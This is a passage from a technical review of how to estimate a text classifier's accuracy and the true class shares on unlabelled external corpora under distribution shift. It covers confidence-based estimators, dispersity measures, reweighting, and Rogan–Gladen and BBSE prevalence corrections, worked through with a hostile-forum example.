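An older result seems to suggest the opposite. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. It proves that, for almost every input, the network's confidence tends to 100 per cent as the input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and computes a linear function within each. As the multiplier grows, the input eventually reaches a region that extends to infinity. From there on, the gap between the scores of any two classes normally grows in proportion to the multiplier. In a two-class network where the gap is 0.1 times the multiplier, confidence is 73 per cent at a multiplier of 10 and 99.995 per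 cent at 100.

The proof needs inputs that can grow without limit, and Hein and colleagues note that it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a maximum. It does not directly apply to text either, because models such as BERT draw their input from a fixed vocabulary and rescale their internal values at every layer, so a document cannot be scaled up in the way the proof requires.

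High confidence on unfamiliar text is nevertheless common in practice. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to detect machine-written text. They trained it on nine of a benchmark's ten kinds of text and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until they had tested it on every kind. The detector gave 99.4 per cent of the 10,000 test texts, half of them human-written, a probability within 0.05 of 0 or 1. Only 69 per cent of these near-certain answers were right. Almost all the errors were human-written texts labelled "machine", and 60.4 per cent of the human-written texts got that label with near-certainty. The published figures imply that the detector called roughly four in five texts machine-written. Yet its AUC averaged 0.934, so here too the ranking was much better than the labels. A fallback on the training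 mix could explain such extreme scores only if almost all the training texts had been machine-written.

A test on medical text gave a milder result. In *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025), four language models had to classify descriptions of symptoms that belonged to none of the six available classes. The entropy of their scores, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, was between 1.0 and 2.1 bits. An even spread across the six classes would have given 2.58 bits, so the models still favoured some classes over others.

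The two theoretical results are compatible because they concern different kinds of unfamiliarity. Hein and colleagues stretch an input so that its signal keeps growing, whereas the unfamiliar inputs that Kang and colleagues studied mostly produced a weaker signal. The network's confidence on a new text depends on whether the text triggers cues that the network has learned. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) cites 2021 work by Pearce and colleagues that is consistent with this, in which overlap between new and familiar features did more than extrapolation to make confidence misleading.

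Kang and colleagues found one of the exceptions when they trained a network to estimate people's ages from photographs. When they blurred the photographs, its estimates drifted towards the constant, but when they added speckled noise, the signal grew stronger and the estimated ages rose. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Similarly, the forum classifier might give a post in unfamiliar slang a score near the training mix, but confidently label a friendly post "hostile" because it contains a swear word. If nearly every post in a corpus contained such a cue, the classifier would confidently label nearly all of them "hostile", even after balanced training.

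### Prompted models that prefer certain labels

A prompted language model can lean towards one of the answers before it has read the document. A simple way to picture this is

log-odds of "yes" = evidence in the text + lean

With a lean of −2, the classifier answers "no" with 88 per cent confidence when a text contains no evidence either way, and it answers "yes" only when the evidence for "yes" is strong. If most texts in the external corpus contain only weak evidence, nearly all the answers will be "no".

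Some models strongly prefer to answer "yes" and others "no", according to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026). That paper also summarises *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which tested whether models share the human tendency to agree with whatever a question asserts. Across 37,975 variations of questions about legal texts, the models instead tended to answer "no" in English. An instruction such as "Is this message hostile? Answer yes or no" could therefore make a corpus look more harmless than it is.

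Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) list several other sources of such a bias in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*. If the prompt includes labelled examples, models tend to favour labels that occur often or late among them. They also favour words that were common in their original training data. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add label length to these sources. The probability of a label with several tokens is the product of the tokens' probabilities, so every extra token lowers it. Suppose a model gives "Sports" a probability of 0.30, and gives the three tokens of "Business & Finance" 0.40, 0.80 and 0.90. The longer label comes to 0.288 and loses, although its first token was the most probable. In their test on questions from Yahoo, the open model Llama 3.1 chose short labels such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often.

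One can measure the lean by replacing the document with text that has no content, such as "N/A", and recording the probability of each label. A common correction divides the model's probabilities for real documents by these baseline values. Without an adjustment for label length, this correction can itself cause a collapse, because it penalises short labels too heavily and pushes the answers towards long ones. On DBpedia, a benchmark with 14 classes, it cut Llama's macro-F1 from 83.4 to 1.0 out of 100, about what a model would score by giving the same answer every time. With the adjustment, the score was 92.5.

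The layout of the prompt can have an equally large effect. In *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, Kumar (2026) tested diffusion language models, which fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right. When one prompt listed all the labels with a yes/no blank for each, the model answered "yes" in the first blank for 99.4 per cent of the texts in GoEmotions, a collection labelled for emotions, and for 100 per cent of the news stories in a Reuters collection. The labels were in alphabetical order, so the model gave nearly every text whichever label came first in the alphabet. Asking about each label in a separate prompt removed this effect of position. On the Reuters stories, it raised macro-F1 from 10.9 to 38.2 but left micro-F1 almost unchanged, so anyone checking only micro-F1 would have missed the fault.

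*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) notes that prompted models tend to be overconfident in text classification, so a classifier's bias toward one answer may not show up as low confidence.

### Formatting, length and truncation

Changes that hardly matter to a human reader can also shift a classifier's answers. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), putting the same texts into capital letters cut a model's accuracy from 68 to 50 per cent and made its confidence less reliable. In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026), a study of detectors for machine-written Russian, removing emphasis markers turned a confident "machine" verdict into "human". The wording stayed the same, but the removal changed which lines the software treated as headings.

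Length matters partly because many classifiers use only the beginning of a document. The detector that Shen and colleagues built uses only the first 512 tokens, so it would classify a text with a human-written opening and a machine-written remainder by the opening alone. Verma's DistilBERT used only 256 tokens, although the average ISOT article is longer. Doubling the limit barely changed its F1 on the ordinary test, but Verma did not repeat this check on the new subjects. Truncation alone can produce a one-class output. If all the court rulings in a collection open with the same page of formalities, a classifier whose limit falls within that page will receive almost the same text each time and give almost the same answer.

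## Can accuracy be read off the classifier's confidence?

A classifier can be badly overconfident on unfamiliar text, like the RoBERTa detector that was nearly certain about almost every text and often wrong. But confidence scores carry some information about accuracy and take no extra work to collect, so researchers have developed several ways to use them to estimate accuracy on an external corpus. The impossibility result of Garg and colleagues applies to all of these methods, so each must rely on an assumption. That assumption determines the method's estimate when the classifier assigns every text to one class.

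### Average confidence and difference of confidences

The simplest estimator, average confidence, uses the classifier's mean confidence on the external corpus as an estimate of its accuracy there. If the forum classifier is on average 97 per cent confident in its 10,000 labels, its estimated accuracy is 97 per cent.

Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2024) proved in *Confidence-Based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* that this estimate is right on average if the classifier is calibrated on the external corpus. Calibration means that accuracy matches confidence at every confidence level, so average confidence also matches overall accuracy.

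They also derive a margin of error by treating each answer as a random draw that is correct with a probability equal to its confidence. For the 10,000 posts, the 95 per cent interval would extend at most about 0.3 percentage points either side of 97 per cent. This interval accounts only for random variation in the draws, not for errors in the confidence scores, so it would be just as narrow in Reading C, where the true accuracy is 52 per cent.

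Difference of confidences (DoC) starts from the known accuracy on the source domain and subtracts the drop in mean confidence:

estimated accuracy = source accuracy − (mean source confidence − mean external confidence)

Suppose the forum classifier's mean confidence was 96 per cent on the source test, where its accuracy was 94 per cent. If its mean confidence on the new forum is 97 per cent, DoC estimates its accuracy there as 94 − (96 − 97), or 95 per cent. This corrects for the two points of overconfidence on the source test, but assumes that the overconfidence has not grown. If the classifier was calibrated on the source domain, DoC gives the same estimate as average confidence.

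Calibration on the source domain may not carry over to new data even when the correct labelling rule stays the same. Kivimäki and colleagues simulated data in which only the proportion of easy and hard cases changed. The true boundary between classes was curved, but one of their models, a logistic regression, could only draw a straight one. They recalibrated it until its calibration error on the source data was 0.1 per cent. As hard cases became more common, its accuracy fell from 80.1 to 51.8 per cent, and its average confidence differed from its accuracy by about 27 points. LightGBM, a more flexible model, fitted the curve well. Its accuracy fell from 92.2 to 86.9 per cent, and its average confidence differed from its accuracy by only about one point.

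### Average Thresholded Confidence

Garg and colleagues proposed Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), which doesn't take the confidence scores at face value. It works in two steps:

1. On labelled source texts, find the threshold *t* for which the share of texts with confidence below *t* equals the classifier's error rate.
2. On the external corpus, take the share of texts with confidence of at least *t* as the estimated accuracy.

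In symbols, with *s*(*x*) for the confidence on text *x*:

share of source texts with *s*(*x*) < *t* = source error

estimated accuracy = share of external texts with *s*(*x*) ≥ *t*

ATC matches the number of texts below the threshold to the number of errors, but those texts need not be the ones the classifier got wrong. It relies on the same threshold also matching the number of errors on the external corpus.

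The forum classifier's source error is 6 per cent, so *t* is the confidence below which 6 per cent of the source posts fall. If 97 per cent of the posts on the new forum score above *t*, ATC estimates 97 per cent accuracy. That is close to the truth in Reading A (97.8 per cent) but 21 points too high in Reading B and 45 points too high in Reading C. The estimate is the same in all three because the scores are the same. In Readings B and C, ATC counts thousands of hostile posts as correctly classified because the classifier confidently labels them "harmless".

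Garg and colleagues included two text datasets in their 2022 tests and classified both with DistilBERT. One contains Amazon reviews, and the other, CivilComments, contains online comments labelled for toxicity. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

| Estimator | Amazon reviews | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, raw scores | 8.0 | 16.8 |
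| Average confidence, recalibrated on source data | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| DoC, recalibrated on source data | 2.3 | 11.0 |
| ATC | 1.6 | 7.1 |

ATC did best on both, but an average error of seven points is larger than many of the accuracy drops a user would want to detect. Its errors were also larger when familiar classes contained kinds of animals or objects that were not in the training data. On four image collections, the errors were between 4 and 10 points for familiar kinds and between 7 and 18 points for new ones. The veiled insults on the forum would also be a new kind within a familiar class.

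Garg and colleagues also analysed a simplified case in which a classifier uses one dependable feature and one shortcut. If only the shortcut's reliability changes, ATC estimates accuracy correctly. But it can overestimate accuracy if the dependable feature becomes weaker, for instance because all the hostility on the new forum is mild.

### Methods that expect a spread of answers

Another group of methods treats it as a warning sign when a classifier assigns every text to the same class. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, point out that a model can be consistently confident but predict only a few of the available classes. They argue that a good classifier should also spread its predictions over the classes, a property they call dispersity. They reason that shifted data often form clusters that do not match the classes learned from the source data, so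 the model predicts some classes too often and others too rarely.

One measure of dispersity is the entropy of the average predicted probabilities. With two classes, it is 1 bit if the predictions are evenly split and 0 if they all fall in one class. The forum classifier labels 46 per cent of the posts "hostile" on its balanced source test and 4 per cent on the new forum. If it is nearly certain of each answer, the entropy is about 0.995 bits on the source test and 0.24 on the new forum. In Reading A, dispersity therefore falls sharply while accuracy rises from 94 to 97.8 per cent.

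Other measures combine dispersity with confidence. The nuclear norm, for example, is the sum of the singular values of the table of predicted probabilities, which has one row per document and one column per class. It is highest when the predictions are both confident and evenly spread across the classes. Converting this score into an accuracy estimate requires a line fitted to other shifted datasets with known labels.

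Confidence optimal transport (COT) estimates accuracy directly. It calculates how much predicted probability would have to move between classes to match a reference mix, and uses that amount as the estimated error rate. Deng and colleagues use an equal mix, while other versions use the mix in the source data. For the forum classifier, both are 50/50. With 4 per cent of the posts labelled "hostile", about 46 per cent of the probability would have to move, so COT estimates an accuracy of about 54 per cent.

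| | Reading A | Reading B | Reading C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 97.8% | 76% | 52% |
| ATC estimate | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| COT estimate | 54% | 54% | 54% |

When the classifier gives uniform, confident answers, ATC estimates high accuracy and COT estimates low accuracy. Each estimate is nearly right only if the method's assumption holds. ATC assumes that confidence has kept its meaning, which fits the case where the new forum really is friendlier, while COT assumes that the classes are still equally common, which fits the case where the classifier has failed. The researcher doesn't know which case applies and wanted the accuracy estimate in order to find out.

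Dispersity methods perform very well when their assumption holds. Deng and colleagues compared 12 measures on four groups of image datasets, fitting a straight line between each measure's scores and the true accuracies. On average, the nuclear norm explained 98 per cent of the variation in accuracy, compared with 89 for ATC and 86 for average confidence.

They also built unbalanced test sets from ImageNet-C, a collection of distorted photographs. The rarest class in each set was between 0.1 and 0.8 times as common as the most common one. Average confidence and DoC tracked accuracy at every level of imbalance, while the measures that use only dispersity did poorly throughout. The combined measures, including the nuclear norm and COT, became less reliable when the ratio fell below 0.4. An earlier version of this work, *Confidence and Dispersity Speak* (2023), listed severe imbalance as a limitation.

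The forum is much more unbalanced than these tests. In Reading A, the ratio of hostile to harmless posts is about 0.02. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and even in the most unbalanced test the most common class made up only about 0.3 per cent of the images, so none of the tests resembles a corpus in which one class makes up 96 per cent.

The choice of method can matter a lot on real data. Deng and colleagues also used the measures to rank different models on the same dataset, and compared those rankings with the true one. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings agree perfectly, and −1 means the order is reversed. For photographs of wild animals, where some species are far more common than others, average confidence scored 0.91 and the entropy measure −0.42. For tissue slides with or without tumours, average confidence scored 0.19 and the entropy measure 0.58.

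Deng and colleagues suggest replacing the equal mix with the true class mix of the new data, if it is known or can be estimated. For the forum, that mix is the prevalence, which is unknown. *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error* (2023) handles imbalance by instead estimating balanced accuracy, the average of the recalls for each class, so that good results on a common class cannot hide failure on a rare one. Balanced accuracy would be 94 per cent in Reading A and 52 per cent in Reading C, where ordinary accuracy is just as low. It is more informative than ordinary accuracy for a one-class output, but no easier to identify without labels.

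### Reweighting the source data

Under covariate shift, importance weighting can estimate accuracy on the external corpus by weighting each source text according to how much more common similar texts are there than in the source corpus.

The weights come from a second classifier, trained to tell source texts from external ones. If *h*(*x*) is its probability that a text is external, and the two samples are equally large, the weight is

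*w*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) / (1 − *h*(*x*))

A source text with *h* = 0.5 counts once, and one with *h* = 0.8 counts four times.

*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) uses the same weights to recalibrate the classifier's scores. Its method, Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE), uses the weighted source data to fit a new function from the classifier's score to the probability of the positive class, then applies that function to the scores on the external corpus. Adding up the resulting probabilities gives an expected confusion matrix, which yields an estimate of accuracy, precision, recall or F1.

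For the forum, PAPE's result depends on the probability of hostility it gives to the 9,600 unmarked posts. An average of 0.2 per cent would imply the 22 missed posts of Reading A, and 49 per cent would imply the 4,700 of Reading C. PAPE takes these probabilities from source posts with similar scores. If the new forum's veiled insults score like harmless source posts, PAPE will count them as harmless, even after reweighting the data.

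Białek and colleagues tested PAPE on US census data, using 959 dataset-model combinations and more than 36,000 batches of 2,000 records. They expressed estimation errors in units of standard error, the typical random variation in a batch of that size. For accuracy, the average error was 0.97 for PAPE, 1.04 for importance weighting, 1.13 for DoC and 1.58 for ATC, compared with 1.62 for assuming that accuracy had not changed. For F1, PAPE's error was 0.90. ATC, which was designed for accuracy, had an error of 2.97, worse than the 2.53 from assuming no change.

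These were tables with a limited number of columns, and text is harder. Białek and colleagues note that PAPE fails under concept shift, cannot assign weights to regions with no source data, and needs more labelled data as the number of features grows. A language model typically represents a text by hundreds of numbers, so the second classifier may separate posts from the two forums almost perfectly. Nearly all source posts then get a weight close to zero, and the estimate depends on the few that resemble posts from the new forum.

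One way around this is to reweight by the classifier's confidence alone. Garg and colleagues tested a version of this, and after recalibration its error was 2.3 points on the Amazon reviews and 10.8 on CivilComments, about the same as DoC's. Reweighting this way requires a stronger assumption, that texts with the same confidence are equally likely to be classified correctly in both domains.

### Raw scores and gradients

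Some newer estimators use information that the confidence score discards. The softmax function depends only on the differences between the raw scores, so raw scores of 3 and 1 give the same probabilities as 12 and 10. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) uses the raw scores themselves. Its method learns reference points in the space of possible scores from labelled source data, some associated with correct answers and others with errors. It then uses the reference points near each new text's scores to estimate the probability that the text was classified correctly, and averages these probabilities to estimate accuracy. If a text's scores are far from all the reference points, the method assigns it the probability that a random guess would be correct.

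Liu and colleagues tested their method on text, images and graphs. On two subsets of Amazon reviews, the better of its two versions had errors of 1.0 and 1.2 points, compared with 2.2 and 2.7 for DoC and 5.9 and 5.8 for ATC. Garg and colleagues had reported an error of 1.6 points for ATC on the same benchmark and ranked it ahead of DoC. Results for one text collection therefore depend a good deal on the model and the subset, and a small published error does not guarantee a small error in another setup. On distorted images from CIFAR-100, Liu and colleagues' method was less accurate than ATC, with an error of 6.6 points against 3.9.

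Liu and colleagues add that average confidence and ATC can mislead when a class was scarce in training but is common in the new data. A classifier trained on few hostile posts may recognise them poorly, but this barely lowers its accuracy on the source data, where they are rare. The threshold ATC learns from that data will be too low for a forum full of hostile posts, so ATC will overestimate the classifier's accuracy there.

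Another approach estimates accuracy from the gradient, which indicates during training how the model's weights should change to reduce its errors. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, compute the size of the last layer's gradient after one step on the unlabelled data, and expect it to be larger when the model generalises poorly. They report clear improvements over earlier methods across many models and shifts. However, computing a gradient requires labels. If the classifier's own answers are used as labels, the gradient for the raw scores shrinks as confidence rises, so a classifier that confidently puts every text in one class will again appear accurate.

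Tests on text are still uncommon. Kivimäki and colleagues found that earlier studies had mostly used images and only occasionally text. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) presents a newer estimator for covariate shift, but it covers only image classification.

### Bounds for causes that the model cannot see

Reweighting can correct only for differences that the model's representation of the text captures. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, distinguish two kinds of information that the representation can miss. The first was never in the text, such as who wrote or labelled it. The second is visible to a human reader but is lost when the model converts the text into numbers. If either kind differs between the source domain and the external corpus, the reweighted estimate will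 be biased.

They limit the size of this bias by the product

ρ × *C*_Y × *C*_D × σ × ν

The data determine σ, which measures how poorly the representation predicts the classifier's errors, and ν, which grows as the weights become more uneven. The user has to choose the other three values. *C*_Y measures how much the missing information would help to predict the errors, *C*_D how much it would change the weights, and ρ how closely these two effects are related. The worst-case error is the reweighted estimate plus the product of all five values.

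Suppose reweighting gives the forum classifier an accuracy of 97 per cent, with σ = 0.2 and ν = 1.5. If the user sets the product of the three chosen values to 0.06, the worst-case accuracy is about 95 per cent. If the user sets it to 0.8, the worst case is 73 per cent, which allows for Reading B but not for Reading C. Lin and colleagues used the bound to train models as well as to evaluate them, and roughly these values gave the best results in two of their training experiments, 0.06 for hate speech on Reddit and Gab and 0.8 for the emotional tone of sentences. The plausible range is therefore wide, but users can narrow it by hiding some known features and measuring how much the estimate changes.

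They tested the bound as an evaluation tool on mathematics problems, not text classification. When they estimated GPT-4.1's performance on altered versions of problems from a well-known benchmark, ordinary adjustment gave overly optimistic estimates. The gap was larger when the alterations changed a problem's logic than when they changed only surface details such as the numbers. They used simpler language models to represent the problems, and most of these representations barely reflected the change in logic, so the weights stayed almost equal, as if the old and new problems came from the same source.

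### Monitoring a classifier over time

These estimators are more useful for monitoring a classifier on a familiar stream of documents than for judging its first run on a new corpus. A platform that has used the same classifier for a year may have labels for earlier months and can check how well an estimator tracked accuracy then. It can use the estimator for an immediate signal between rounds of labelling. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) recommends confidence measures for this purpose when true outcomes arrive late, but warns that under concept shift a model may stay confident in answers that have become wrong.

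Kivimäki and colleagues require, at minimum, that an estimator's average error be smaller than the change in accuracy it is meant to detect. In their simulations with a straight boundary between the classes, recalibrated average confidence was off by 1.3 points on average in batches of 500, while the accuracy of most models fell by about three points. That error is small enough to detect a lasting decline, but too large to trust the estimate for every batch. They advise using these estimators only where no concept shift is expected, and checking the incoming data separately for unfamiliar cases.

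## Can the true class shares be recovered if only the mix of classes has changed?

If the shift is pure label shift, a researcher can put the recall and false positive rate measured in the source test into the predicted-share equation, along with the share of the new texts that the classifier labels positive, and solve for prevalence. Epidemiologists have done this for decades, and a branch of machine learning called quantification has built on the same idea.

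### Solving for prevalence

Under label shift, the posts within each class read as they did before. Since the classifier's answer depends only on the text, it should mark the same share of hostile posts, and of harmless ones, as on the old forum. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) prove this in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. Recall and the false positive rate therefore carry over, and rearranging the equation gives

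prevalence = (predicted share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) presented it for medical screening and showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues give an example in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. In an East African survey, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3 per cent) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. An earlier validation study had found a recall of 0.941 and a false positive rate of 0.031, so the corrected prevalence is 2.4 per cent. Its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the estimate is consistent with a prevalence of zero. Most of this uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, because the validation study included only 32 people without HIV, one of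 whom tested positive.

Researchers have recently begun applying the formula to language models that grade other models' answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), for example, uses it to correct the share of answers that such a model marks as right.

### More than two classes

Lipton and colleagues extend the correction to any number of classes and call the method Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE). It needs only the classifier's answers, which may be biased or poorly calibrated. Suppose a classifier sorts posts into threats, insults and harmless posts, with these invented results on the source test:

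| | Truly a threat | Truly an insult | Truly harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled threat | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Labelled insult | 40% | 70% | 2% |
| Labelled harmless | 10% | 20% | 98% |

On a new forum, it labels 11 per cent of posts as threats, 16.4 per cent as insults and 72.6 per cent as harmless. Writing *t*, *i* and *h* for the true shares, each row gives one equation:

0.110 = 0.50*t* + 0.10*i* + 0.00*h*

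0.164 = 0.40*t* + 0.70*i* + 0.02*h*

0.726 = 0.10*t* + 0.20*i* + 0.98*h*

The solution is 20 per cent threats, 10 per cent insults and 70 per cent harmless posts. Counting the labels would have suggested, wrongly, that insults were more common than threats. In matrix form, with *C* for the table,

true shares = *C*⁻¹ × predicted shares

The method requires label shift, source examples of every class that occurs in the external corpus, and an invertible matrix *C*, meaning that no column is a weighted combination of the others. If the classifier assigned each label at the same rate to threats as to insults, their columns would be identical, and only their combined share could be recovered from the output. With two classes, *C* is invertible as long as recall and the false positive rate differ.

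The condition can fail when a class is so rare in the source data that the classifier never predicts it. Lipton and colleagues suggest merging that class with another, or using the average class probabilities instead of the final labels.

### When the estimate becomes unstable

Even when the equations have a solution, it may be too imprecise to use. The denominator of the two-class formula, recall minus the false positive rate, is called Youden's J. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when J is small, because any error in the numerator is divided by J. With the forum classifier's source error rates, J is 0.88, and an error of one percentage point in the predicted share moves the estimate by 1.1 points. If recall were 0.10, J would be 0.08, and the same error would move the estimate by 12.5 points. If J is zero, the classifier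 marks the same share of posts whatever the prevalence, so that share can't be used to estimate prevalence.

For several classes, the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix plays a similar role. It is zero when the matrix is not invertible, and halving it quadruples the upper bound that Lipton and colleagues prove for the squared error of the estimated class ratios.

Even when J is large, a small error in the false positive rate can make the corrected prevalence of a rare class very inaccurate. For the new forum, the correction gives a prevalence of 2.3 per cent if the false positive rate is 0.02, 1.1 per cent if it is 0.03, and zero if it is 0.04. The same problem arises in any corpus that a classifier labels almost entirely "harmless", because false positives may account for most of the few posts it flags.

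### One answer for all three readings

For the 400 marked posts, the correction is

(0.04 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.023

This is the true prevalence in Reading A. The correction also returns 2.3 per cent in Readings B and C, where the true values are 25 and 50 per cent, because it uses the same predicted share on the new forum and the same error rates from the old one in all three. With Reading B's actual recall of 0.10, the formula would correctly give 25 per cent, but measuring that recall requires labels from the new forum. The correction can therefore estimate the prevalence if the new forum is friendlier, but it cannot test whether it is.

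A margin of error doesn't reveal the problem either. If the source test contained 1,000 posts of each class, Rogan and Gladen's variance formula gives a 95 per cent interval of about 1.2 to 3.3 per cent, which is far from the true share in both B and C.

In Verma's fake-news audit, DistilBERT had near-zero error rates on the old subjects. Using those rates to correct its predictions on the new subjects would have left the estimated share of fake articles at about 80 per cent, when the true share was 11.9 per cent.

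### The range check

A researcher can check one consequence of label shift from the predicted share alone. The share would equal the false positive rate if nobody on the forum were hostile and recall if everybody were, so it must lie between these two values, which are 0.02 and 0.90 for the forum classifier. If it falls outside this range, the correction gives a prevalence below 0 or above 100 per cent. Edwards and colleagues point out that no true prevalence could have produced such a share with those error rates.

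The earlier case of 50 marked posts falls outside the range, with a corrected prevalence of −1.7 per cent. But a result has to fall outside the range by more than sampling error to refute the assumption that only the mix of classes has changed. With 1,000 harmless posts in the source test, a measured false positive rate of 0.02 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.012 to 0.031, so 150 marked posts would not refute it.

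A predicted share inside the range is not evidence that the assumption holds. While the false positive rate stays at 0.02, a fall in recall can push the predicted share below the range only if recall drops below 0.02. Readings B and C therefore both pass the check. The check is weakest for classifiers with the best source scores, because a recall near 1 and a false positive rate near 0 allow almost any share, including DistilBERT's 80 per cent.

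Researchers often replace impossible estimates with the nearest possible value. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a classifier to find similar pairs of points in reviews of scientific papers. The classifier's false positive rate was 0.032, and the study sets the corrected share to zero whenever the predicted share is lower than that. This is reasonable if the shortfall is due to chance (the rate comes from three errors in 94 pairs), but readers who see only the zero can't tell that the range check failed.

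An estimate of zero can also be wrong. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model checked conversations with automated transaction agents for defects. It flagged nothing in one batch, although human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects. The correction cannot produce an estimate above zero when the predicted share is zero.

### Quantification

Quantification is the task of estimating class shares in a set of unlabelled documents, rather than labelling each document correctly. Moreo traces its origin as a machine-learning task to a 2005 paper by George Forman. The simplest quantification method, "classify and count", uses the classifier's predicted shares without correction. "Adjusted classify and count" is the same as the Rogan–Gladen correction. Lipton and colleagues learned of this earlier work, including epidemiological work from 1966, only after submitting their paper.

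In social science, this work began with a 2010 paper by Hopkins and King, whose method estimates the mix of categories without classifying individual documents. It records how often combinations of words occur in each category of a hand-labelled set, then finds the mix of categories that best reproduces the frequencies in the whole collection. This works if people write about each category in the same way in both sets, which is again label shift. Jerzak and colleagues found that this kind of direct estimation can be less accurate when the meaning of language changes between the two sets, or when the categories use very similar language. Their revised method gave substantially better results across 73 datasets.

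Other methods use the classifier's scores. Distribution matching takes the spread of scores for each class in the source data and searches for the mix of classes that comes closest to the spread in the external corpus. Expectation-maximisation, which *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) names with the confusion-matrix approach as the two dominant methods, alternates between two steps:

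1. Adjust each document's class probabilities to the current estimate of the class mix.
2. Average the adjusted probabilities to get a new estimate of the mix, and repeat until it stops changing.

For example, a post's hostility score of 0.70 in the balanced source domain drops to 0.09 if the current estimate is that 4 per cent of posts are hostile. Moreo reports that this method performs extremely well under label shift. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, it needs a classifier calibrated on the source domain.

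These methods use more of the data than a single count, so they allow a stricter check of the label-shift assumption. Lipton and colleagues propose reweighting the source texts to the estimated class mix and testing whether they match the external texts to within sampling error. A poor match is evidence against label shift, but covariate shift can also produce a good match. In the earlier example of two bell curves, the reweighted source data match the new forum perfectly, but prevalence is about 9 per cent if the shift was in fact covariate shift.

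Most of the field's evidence comes from tests designed so that only the mix of classes changes (label shift). *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that researchers have studied covariate shift and concept shift considerably less.

### Accuracy estimates with a margin of error

Once the class mix is known, the source error rates also determine the rest of the confusion matrix, and therefore accuracy, precision and any other measure computed from it. In *LEAP*, Volpi, Moreo Fernandez and Sebastiani (2025) wrote this as a system of linear equations and found that their methods tended to predict accuracy better than existing ones under label shift. Applying the same reasoning to the forum gives Reading A, and so an estimated accuracy of 97.8 per cent, whichever reading is true.

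*Uncertainty-aware classifier accuracy prediction under prior probability shift* (Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2026) presents three methods that estimate a classifier's accuracy and the uncertainty of that estimate. Two build on quantification methods and the third is Bayesian. All three were competitive with strong existing methods, and one of them often gave the best balance between accurate estimates and good uncertainty intervals.

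Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, instead calculate a range for the class mix. They start with a confidence interval for every entry of the confusion matrix and every predicted share, and keep every class mix that fits some set of values within those intervals. To test the method on news articles and other data, they used it to build sets of candidate labels that should contain the right label 90 per cent of the time. When the class mix changed drastically, sets based on the full range still met that target, but sets based on a single best estimate of the mix fell short.

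The guarantee requires exact label shift, meaning that only the mix of classes has changed. In a test with street photographs from Singapore and Boston, where label shift probably did not hold, coverage fell below 90 per cent even with the true class mix. The wider ranges offset some of the error, but this effect shrinks as the samples grow.

### Which texts fit the assumption?

Wu and Resnick (2024) suggest in *Calibrate-Extrapolate* that researchers ask how the labels come about. A buyer forms an opinion of a product before writing the review, so the label shapes the text, which fits label shift. With toxicity, readers assign the label after seeing the text. In such cases, stable calibration may be a more plausible assumption, meaning that texts with the same score are equally likely to be toxic in both corpora.

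They simulated both situations with a strong and a weak classifier. The table gives the true and estimated shares of the positive class in the new data.

| How labels arise | Classifier | True share | Estimate assuming label shift | Estimate assuming stable calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shapes text | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Label shapes text | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
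| Text shapes label | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Text shapes label | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

The wrong assumption shifts the estimated share by a few percentage points when the classifier is strong, but with the weak classifier it can make a class that is a third of the texts appear to be nearly all of them. The strong classifier in this simulation stays strong on the new data, and a researcher whose classifier outputs only one class cannot assume the same of theirs.

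Wu and Resnick also estimated the weekly share of toxic comments about news on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube in 2022. They used Perspective API and about 1,150 human-labelled comments per platform from August 2021. The choice between assuming label shift and assuming stable calibration affected the estimates far more than sampling error did. Towards the end of the year, Twitter/X was estimated to be less toxic than Reddit under label shift, but more toxic under stable calibration.

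In May 2022, Perspective API began giving many comments much lower scores. Wu and Resnick fitted a separate calibration curve for the new version, but the estimates based on label shift still fell sharply and immediately, while those based on stable calibration changed little. Toxicity is unlikely to have dropped on all three platforms just then, so they consider stable calibration the better assumption for this task.

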